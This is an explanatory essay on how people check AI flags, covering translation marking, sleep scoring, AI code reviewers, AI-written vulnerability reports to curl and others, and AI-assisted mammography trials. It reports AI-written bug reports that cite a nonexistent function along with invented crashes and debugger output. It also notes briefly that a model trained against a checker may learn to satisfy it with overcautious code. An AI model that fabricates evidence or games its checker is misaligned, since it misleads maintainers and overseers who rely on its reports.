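Annotators also agreed more with each other. The correlation between two people's scores for the same passage was 0.53 with GPT-4's marks and 0.38 without. But people who start from the same marks will tend to agree even where those marks are wrong. Zouhar and colleagues point to a likely case of this, in which the translation system that ranked best with GPT-4's help was GPT-4 itself. They suggest using two different models to mark the errors, which could reduce this bias.

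They also tried skipping the passages in which GPT-4 marked nothing. This would save nearly a quarter of the work, and it changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. Skipping is sensible for ranking systems, since a few missed errors rarely affect an average, but not for finding every error. Translators added marks to about one in eight of the passages GPT-4 left unmarked, and experts might have added more.

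The method has since become easier to use. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes an evaluation tool that includes AI marking as an option. WMT's main competition used the tool in 2026, but it also supports unaided marking, so the organisers may not have used the AI's help.

### Newer tests

No direct replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest recent test involves sleep recordings, in which specialists look for arousals, brief sleep disturbances that help diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) set their detector's threshold using the F2 score, which favours recall. Eight professional scorers marked recordings by hand and then revised their work with the AI's suggestions. The averages below use a consensus of human scorers as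 the answer key, which contains 76 arousals.

| | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 53 | 61 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Scorers with the AI | 64 | 90 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 73 | 137 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The scorers found 11 more arousals but also had 29 more false alarms, so their recall improved while their F1 stayed the same. In the face study, people corrected the high-recall AI's boxes well enough to raise F1 by almost six points.

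The difference probably arises because some false alarms are easier to recognise than others. People can see that a cushion isn't a face. But sleep scorers' agreement on what counts as an arousal was barely better than chance (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so they have no firm basis for rejecting a doubtful suggestion. The results also depend on whose annotations are treated as correct. Both the AI and the assisted scorers did significantly better than scorers working alone when judged against the clinical annotations that the AI had learned from. Some of the 29 extra false alarms may therefore be arousals by one standard and not by the other.

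*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld its uncertain predictions. Withholding them protected the clinicians from some of the AI's bad advice but increased their false negatives. The clinicians were making treatment decisions rather than searching, but the result is consistent with Stall Catchers, where an AI that seldom reported a stall did little to help players catch one.

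The experiments are good evidence for using a high-recall AI where misses are the bigger problem and reviewers can recognize a false alarm at a glance. How much of the benefit comes from the threshold is unclear. Inkpen and colleagues changed only the tuning, but their participants didn't have to search. Xu and colleagues studied a real search, but they changed the tracker along with the threshold. The difference between threshold settings may also be smaller today, because a better detector misses fewer faces even at a high threshold, leaving the annotator fewer boxes to draw.

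A team can run the missing comparison on its own material, using the same detector, tracker and clean-up filters at two thresholds. Each annotator should work with both settings, on different clips randomly assigned to each, so that differences in annotators' speed affect both settings equally. The answer key should come from people who haven't seen the AI's boxes from either setting.

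## When checking a flag is expensive: code review and bug reports

An annotator can delete a false face track with two clicks, but an expert may need an hour to refute a false claim about software. Maja Trębacz, who built a code reviewer with colleagues at OpenAI, said in a talk about it that she first thought several AI comments on her own code were wrong. She discovered that the AI was right only after an hour of digging.

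Slow checks weaken the case for high-recall AI. In the earlier example, a suspected bug that took 10 minutes to check was worth showing if it had more than a 43% chance of being real. If checking takes 25 minutes, the cutoff rises to 86%.

### Contractors with pre-written critiques

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, was an early attempt to help people with this kind of checking. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed such code, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from comments that CriticGPT had already filled in. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code. They took a median of about 50 minutes per example, although the programs were short.

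Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, but they seldom added their own. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. The teams' critiques were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone.

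So the contractors improved precision, but the team's recall stayed about where the AI had left it. The contractors probably had little to add, since they made fewer comments without help and some didn't know the Python libraries involved. This comparison also used programs in which an earlier contractor had already noticed a bug, so it is weak evidence about bugs that people usually overlook.

CriticGPT had a setting that worked much like a detector's threshold. To write a critique, the system made the model quote a piece of the code and comment on it, sampled four versions, kept the best two, and extended them with another comment. After four rounds it had 28 critiques of different lengths. It then chose the one with the highest total:

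total = quality score + length setting × number of comments

The quality score came from a second model trained to predict contractors' ratings. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 for quality and one with five comments scores 0.4. The longer critique ranks higher if the length setting is above 0.2, because its three extra comments then add more than the 0.6 it loses in quality.

McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments. Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but also made more false claims. When contractors deleted comments, the teams made fewer false claims than the AI alone at a similar level of thoroughness. McAleese and colleagues wanted better training data for ChatGPT but didn't know which setting would be best for that. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and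 training for each setting.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, people who read the objection agreed 24% of the time that there was a substantial problem. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, they found a substantial problem 6% of the time. The objections therefore helped locate problems, but about three-quarters of them led to no substantial problem. Persuasive critiques may also have misled readers in some of the 24%.

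### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI later put a code reviewer into everyday use. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day for outside developers, as well as changes to OpenAI's own code. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for precision, partly because developers lose trust in a noisy tool.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors edited the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues also report an overall rate of 52.7%.

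These shares are only a rough guide to precision. A developer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is too small to matter, or follow a wrong one because that is quicker than checking it. An alternative is to have outsiders judge the comments, but Trębacz said in her talk that even very experienced engineers hired to do this found it hard to tell whether a comment was right when the code wasn't theirs.

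Recall is harder to measure. The team tested the reviewer on problems that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. Even with little computing time, it found a large share of the serious ones, and extra time mostly reduced false alarms. The test can't include bugs that both versions miss, so the true recall is probably lower.

Most earlier systems saw only the changed lines and perhaps some of the code around them. When the team gave its GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and also raised fewer false alarms, which moving a threshold can't achieve together.

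The team's training checks can be more sensitive because no developer has to read their flags. They can also use extra information about what the task requires, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker both to train a model and to review code for developers. A model trained to satisfy the checker may learn to write overcautious or oddly styled code that frustrates users. Developers would get a reviewer that flags too much.

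### AI-written vulnerability reports

OpenAI can decide how readily its own AI reviewer comments on code, but the maintainers of an open-source project can't set the threshold for reports that strangers send them. Writing a report with AI takes the sender almost no effort, and the maintainers then have to find out whether it is true.

The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. According to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, many of the early AI-written reports of vulnerabilities (bugs an attacker could use) were worthless. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) includes an example that attributes a vulnerability to a function that doesn't exist, with an invented crash and invented output from a debugging tool as evidence.

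curl used to pay rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg tried asking senders to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026.

By April the invented bugs were no longer a problem, but the team had more reports to check than ever. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that almost all of them involved AI. The share that proved to be real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, about the level before AI. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that in May he was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

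Better reports also take longer to reject. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function by searching for its name. If the report correctly describes how the code behaves, she has to decide whether that behaviour is dangerous, which depends on how people use the program and what they learn from its documentation. Stenberg says assessing an issue takes hours to days. If the average were three hours, the team would spend about 19 hours checking reports for each vulnerability it confirmed.

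The curl team closed its inbox for vulnerability reports on 1 July and planned to reopen it on 3 August (Pinggy, *curl's Summer of Bliss*, 2026). Anyone who found a real vulnerability during those weeks would have had to wait to report it.

Scans of curl's code show that precision also depends on what counts as a target. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) discusses a report made with Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The report also covered about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

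Another AI scan produced 45 findings, of which the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered 36 to be ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026). The scan's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for bugs of any kind. Following the advice in one of the four wrong findings would have created the vulnerability it described.

Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

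In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, questions whether outside reports still deserve priority. He argues that maintainers can now run the same models as the people who send them reports. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and he thinks a stranger's report is little more help with that than an AI's raw output.

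Inboxes can fail because of high volume as well as low precision. Casey Ellis, who writes about vulnerability disclosure, estimates in *Needle problem?* (2026) that real and false reports have both increased tenfold. Precision would then be the same as before, but maintainers would need ten times as many hours to check everything. Ellis says the queues that are failing are the ones built never to miss anything.

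Stenberg also quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would cost $128,000. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. The 30 minutes is an assumption by Contrast, which sells security tools, but even at one minute each, checking would cost more than ten times as much as the scan.

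### Programmes that check findings before reporting them

Some AI companies now pay people to check findings before maintainers see them. The largest published example is from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
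| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched, out of all 5,087 reported | 629 |

The firms try to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is, and write a report if it is real. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. The firms had reviewed about one candidate in six, and many confirmed bugs were still unreported.

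Fixing is even slower. Openwall (2026) quoted an earlier version of these figures on 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. By November, the number reported but not patched had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers had patched roughly three a day over that period, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

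The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, while curl accepted one in five from Mythos. The two figures measure different things, since the 94.2% includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers won't fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The firms also started with the findings the AI rated as serious, so the percentage may not hold for unreviewed candidates.

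Judging a bug's severity seems to be harder for the AI than telling whether the bug exists. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

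Patrick Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also doubts the high share of confirmed findings. At the time, Anthropic's public ledger listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed. But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it replaces it with an edited version, so the 247 aren't all false alarms. Garrity's argument that delay creates wasted work is stronger. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them.

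Microsoft and GitHub tried sending open-source maintainers fewer reports and including proposed fixes. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 reports for six projects. GitHub removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers checked the findings by hand and worked out fixes. The checking took about two days per project, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99. One of them said it used to take 30 to 60 minutes just to read and understand a security report.

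The same bug-finding system led to 59 reports to Linux kernel developers, who had accepted 38 fixes by the time Zhang (2026) summarised the work in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*. Both shares are well above the one in eight that maintainers had patched for Anthropic. The programmes differ too much in size and timing to attribute the whole difference to the proposed fixes, but the fixes do save maintainers a step.

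### Making rejection cheap again

Whether a filter lowers the team's recall depends on how much time the team has. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 flags, 100 of which are real bugs, and each flag takes an hour to check. A team that judges every flag correctly would find all 100 bugs in 1,000 hours. If it had only 200 hours and checked flags in the order they arrived, it would find about 20.

Now suppose the AI can write a working test for 60 of the real bugs and 40 of the false alarms, and a flag with a test takes 15 minutes to check. Suppose also that a second AI would pass 90% of the real bugs and 10% of the false alarms. Here is what the team could do with its 200 hours.

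| Approach | Hours used | Real bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags as they arrive | 200 | 20 |
| Add evidence that halves every checking time | 200 | 40 |
| Check only the flags with a working test | 25 | 60 |
| Check those first, then some of the others | 200 | 68 |
| Check only the flags that the second AI passes | 180 | 90 |

The second AI discards ten real bugs, so using it would lower recall from 100% to 90% for a team with 1,000 hours to check flags. For a team with only 200 hours, using it raises recall from 20% to 90%.

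**A reproducing test** is a small program or input that makes the bug happen. The maintainer needs to run it herself, because the output pasted into a report can be invented, as curl's team discovered. If the test reproduces the bug, the behaviour is real, but it may not be a security problem. Requiring a test excludes bugs that are hard to trigger on demand, such as those that depend on exact timing. The maintainer can instead check flags with tests first, which keeps the other flags in the queue, although they may wait a long time.

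**A pointer to evidence** helps the maintainer find the relevant code or documentation quickly. For example, CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted piece of code. Asking for a pointer needn't lower recall if the AI can still report a problem it can't tie to one passage. If every flag must quote a single passage, the AI may leave out bugs that span many parts of a program. McAleese and colleagues say they didn't investigate such bugs.

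**Ranking by severity** keeps every flag but changes the order in which the team checks them. If the ratings are good, a team that runs out of time will have found more of the serious bugs and fewer of the minor ones. If the AI rates 915 of 1,000 flags high or critical, a team that can check only 200 is choosing almost at random from those 915. Ratings from outsiders can be even less useful, and LWN quotes a complaint that every report arrives labelled critical.

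Severity also isn't the only thing that matters when hours are short. It is better to start with the flags that have the highest expected value per hour:

priority = chance of being real × value of fixing it / checking time

A flag with a 90% chance of being real, worth 10 hours of saved work and needing 15 minutes to check, has a priority of 36. A flag with a 10% chance, worth 100 hours and needing five hours to check, has a priority of 2. The team should check the first flag first, even though fixing the second bug would save ten times as much work if it is real.

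**A second AI that filters the first one's flags** can discard real bugs, so the combined recall is the product of the two systems' recalls. If the first finds 80% of the bugs and the second passes 90% of those, people who check the remaining flags can find at most 72%. The filter will help less if it makes the same mistakes as the first AI. In the Mythos scan of curl, the AI rechecked every finding against the source code before listing it, but three of the five vulnerabilities it listed were still false alarms. The filter should therefore have something the first AI lacked, such as the project's documentation or a way to run the code.

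Filtering out exact duplicates is safer, since one report of each bug is enough, and it is worth doing before anyone contacts the maintainers. In November, Anthropic lowered several of its totals, mostly because many of its reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones.

The team can use the elusion test to find out how many real bugs a filter discards, but the test takes a long time when each check does. In the example, the second AI drops 820 flags, ten of which are real bugs. Checking a random 100 of those flags would take half the team's 200 hours and find only about one bug. A faster method is to run the filter on reports of bugs that the project has already fixed and count how many it would have dropped. This will probably make the filter look better than it is, because it tests only bugs that somebody managed to find and confirm.

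## Who looks first: the order of work in medical screening

Like a filter, the order in which the reviewer and the AI look changes what the reviewer sees. In breast-cancer screening, the AI can look before, after or at the same time as the radiologist, and it can select which cases get a second reader. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) independently, and a consensus meeting settles the doubtful cases. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

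Screening staff use "recall" to mean calling a woman back for further tests, though "callback" is a clearer word. Doctors use "sensitivity" for the other sense of recall, the share of targets found. Specificity is the share of healthy women whose mammograms the readers correctly pass as normal.

| Order of work | Misses | False alarms | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI marks the image while the radiologist reads | Fewer if she acts on good marks, more if she neglects unmarked areas | More if she believes bad marks | Slightly longer |
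| The radiologist reads first and the AI then checks | Fewer, because the AI can only add cases | More, unless someone reviews the additions | No saving, unless the AI replaces a second reader |
| The AI sorts cases by risk and people concentrate on the risky ones | Depends on what the AI rates as low-risk | Depends on how people read the risky cases | Much shorter |
| The AI gives an alert only when the radiologist has called a high-risk case normal | Fewer | Slightly more | Slightly longer |

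### Marks on every image

The United States approved the first computer-aided detection programs in 1998, long before deep learning. They put up to four marks on the average screening mammogram, and the radiologist decided which marks to follow up.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists on 120 cases. In 31 cases, the woman had developed cancer after radiologists passed her mammogram as normal. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, and called back 24% of the other women instead of 17%. Because a quarter of the cases had cancer, that is about two extra callbacks for each extra cancer identified. If 5 women in 1,000 had cancer, the same changes would mean about 140 extra callbacks for each extra cancer.

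Results in ordinary clinics were similar. Seven American facilities started using the software between 1998 and 2002.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Callbacks per 1,000 | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Recall | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The rise in recall could easily be due to chance, since only 156 women in the second period had cancer. If it was real, finding one more cancer took about 157 extra callbacks and 15 extra biopsies. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, which NEJM Clinician summarises, found a much smaller rise in callbacks, from 8.4% to 8.9%, and no change in recall.

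*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. By 2015, the software cost Americans more than $400 million a year.

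Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, recall was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This comparison removes differences between readers, but a radiologist may have used the software at one clinic and worked without it at another. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the comparison.

The time needed to check the marks doesn't seem to be the main reason high-recall marking failed here when it helped face annotators. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women and produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. At five seconds each, 3,000 marks would take about four hours to check, which isn't much time to spend on finding a cancer.

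But the radiologist has to dismiss nearly all of the marks. If she believed just 1% of the false ones, she could call back 30 healthy women for each extra cancer found. If she got used to dismissing marks, she might also dismiss one that showed a real cancer. False marks are also harder to recognise on a mammogram than in video, because a harmless shadow can look a lot like a tumour.

The marks also didn't save the radiologist any work, whereas an AI's box around a face saves an annotator from drawing one. The radiologist still has to read the whole mammogram, because she could miss more cancers than before if she checked only the marked areas. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions when the software hadn't marked them.

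The older software did better as a substitute for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial in England, where most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both ways. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and one radiologist with the software found 198. Callbacks rose from 3.4% with two radiologists to 3.9% with one radiologist and the software. But the trial didn't compare either arrangement with one radiologist working without software, so we can't tell how many of the 198 cancers the software helped to find.

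Modern marks are more accurate. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) studied a screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, where both radiologists could see the output of a deep-learning system as they read. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that the programme found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 5.8 before, and called back 61, up from 54. That is only about two extra callbacks for each extra cancer. However, the two periods involved different women, and the 54% rise in cancers found is larger than the rise in any of the trials described below, so the AI probably didn't cause all of it.

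### The radiologist reads first

If the radiologist reads the image before she sees the AI's marks, the marks can't distract her or make her neglect the rest of it. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested this order with 55,581 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. Any case the AI scored above a set risk threshold then went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Since both radiologists and the AI read every mammogram, the researchers could also calculate what a smaller team would have found, and Sossavi and colleagues list the results.

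| Who read | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Callbacks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 29.3 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4.70 | 28.0 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 4.84 | 31 |
| The AI alone | 4.43 | 15.5 |

Adding the AI to two radiologists led to one more cancer being found for about every 3,000 women screened, with about five extra callbacks per additional cancer, and saved no reading time. When the AI replaced one of the radiologists, human readings fell by half and the pair still found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did. Adding the second radiologist back would take about 7,000 more readings for each extra cancer found.

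The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the callbacks. But people still decided which flagged cases to call back, so the study did not test screening without radiologists.

These figures also show how badly capture-recapture can underestimate misses. The radiologists found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women, the AI found 4.43, and together they found 4.84, so both found 4.09 of the same cancers. The formula then estimates a total of 4.87, which implies that both missed only 0.03 per 1,000. Yet in another Swedish trial at about the same time, more than 1.5 women per 1,000 developed cancer between screenings. Some of those cancers would have been invisible on any mammogram, but the gap is so large that radiologists and AI must also be missing many of the same visible cancers.

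The consensus meeting limits callbacks. Sossavi and colleagues include a German simulation of a team with one radiologist, an AI and no meeting, in which a flag from either was enough for a callback. The team would have raised callbacks from 134 to as many as 255 per 1,000 without detecting any more cancers.

The threshold also has to suit the clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's AI on past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and increased the number of cancers found by 17.7%. When the researchers later ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed recalibrating.

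### The AI sorts the cases

The strongest evidence for any of the four arrangements comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists saw the AI's marks only on mammograms that scored 8 or more. They were supposed to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the case was an obvious false alarm.

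*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found, callbacks and readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

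| | With the AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Callbacks per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Callbacks without cancer per 1,000 | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With the AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only 83 more callbacks. The older software led to about 157 extra callbacks for each additional cancer found.

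The results on interval cancers are less clear. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. That met the trial's requirement to rule out a 20% increase, but it doesn't show that the AI prevented any interval cancers.

The rise in recall may overstate the improvement. Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. If the AI had helped find 76 more cancers without preventing any interval cancers, recall would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. The published rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers with the AI, 82 compared with 93.

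Many of those extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may improve treatment. Others might never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade, which is more dangerous. The next round of screening should help separate early detection from overdiagnosis, because cancers that were found early won't appear in it.

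MASAI changed both the number of readers and the marks they saw, so it can't show which mattered more. Sorting alone could help because it puts most of the cancers in one group. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found. If a tenth of all women get that score and 6 in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, about 5% of the women in the top group have cancer. That is about nine times the usual rate, which may make the two people who read each of these cases less likely to overlook a cancer.

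In the other pile, fewer than one case in 1,000 has cancer, and only one person reads each case. The 87% figure also overstates how well the sorting works, because it covers only cancers that radiologists noticed. The same version gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening, so sorting works less well on the cancers that people most need help finding.

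AITIC, a Spanish trial published in 2026, went further and let the AI clear low-risk cases without any human reading. Two radiologists read the remaining cases with the AI's help. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, by the AI's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed both this way and by standard double reading. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Callbacks rose by 14.8%, too much to stay within the trial's limit.

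The rise came from ordinary mammograms, which found 1.6 more cancers and led to about 13 more callbacks per 1,000 women, or about eight callbacks for each extra cancer. With tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles, the numbers of cancers found and callbacks stayed about the same. No trial published in 2026 seems to have compared an AI reading every case alone with an AI and a radiologist, so ScreenTrustCAD is still the closest comparison.

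An AI can also direct women to a better test instead of a second reader. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high among those who had an MRI scan as among those who did not. This approach could help find cancers that no one can see on a mammogram.

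### Alerts only on disagreement

Unlike the older software, a safety net lets the radiologist read without marks. The AI alerts her only if she calls a case normal that it rates as highly suspicious. It then shows her the suspicious area, and she either changes her decision or keeps it.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of this arrangement that covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged more than half of all cases as normal in the radiologists' worklist. Two radiologists still read every case, and a woman was in the AI group if at least one of them used the AI viewer.

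| Safety net in the AI group | Cases |
|---|---|
| All women | 260,739 |
| The AI's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| The radiologist had called the case normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| She changed her decision | 1,077 |
| The programme called the woman back | 541 |
| Doctors found cancer | 204 |

Fewer than one case in 100 produced a visible alert, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were about an eighth of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but the other radiologist reading the case may have flagged some. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

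The tags for normal cases could save far more time than the safety net. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged cases and called back 1,905 women, or 95 for each cancer. The average reading took 39 seconds, so finding each cancer took about 84 hours of reading by one radiologist, or roughly twice that with two readers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving these cases unread would have cut readings by 56.7% and callbacks by 15%, while still finding 16.7% more cancers than the control group. PRAIM didn't time the control group, so it can't show how many hours the AI saved.

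The tags may have made radiologists less careful. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged cases, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 20, and the radiologists may have chosen different kinds of cases to read with the AI. Even if the difference is real, it amounts to about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the safety net found.

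### What PRAIM's design can and can't show

PRAIM wasn't randomised, and the radiologists' choice of software distorted its results. Some used the AI viewer for cases the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the control group with a larger share of suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and weight the data so that the two groups matched on the AI's tag and on which radiologists had read the case.

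| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Callbacks per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Callbacks per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancers found and reversed the difference in callbacks. The reversal probably happened because radiologists who call back many women used the AI more often. The mix of cases can't explain it, because the AI group had more normal-looking cases and so should have had fewer callbacks to begin with. Correcting for differences between radiologists is sensible, but it means the claim that callbacks didn't rise depends on the statistical model.

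Eisemann and colleagues also ran their analysis on an imaginary treatment that should have had no effect. The difference in cancers found was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain in the main result, a 17.6% increase. About 0.6 of the extra 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a concern too.

Before-and-after studies have a different weakness, because anything else that changed at the same time can affect the result. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a rise from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers detected per 1,000 in Denmark after the introduction of AI, with about 20% fewer callbacks and a third less reading. Newer equipment or different staff could account for part of these improvements.

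Simulations on old mammograms tend to have the opposite bias. If only the AI flagged a woman, nobody called her back, so a cancer that was never diagnosed counts as a false alarm by the AI. This may be why Sossavi and colleagues, who pooled 13 studies that were mostly simulations, found no overall increase in cancers detected. In their analysis, sorting cut callbacks by 11% and first readings by 44% to 70%. Replacing a reader with the AI had an uncertain effect on callbacks, anywhere from 10% fewer to 39% more.

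Evidence from randomised trials is still limited. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that only one trial (MASAI), with one AI system in one country, has shown an increase in cancers found. England launched a much larger trial in November 2026, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

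### Matching the order to the costs

Sorting is the best choice when reviewers' time is scarce and most cases clearly contain no target. The main risk is missing a target in the low-risk pile, so a team that stops reading that pile should keep checking a random sample of it. If any such miss would be unacceptable, the team can follow MASAI and keep one reader on every case.

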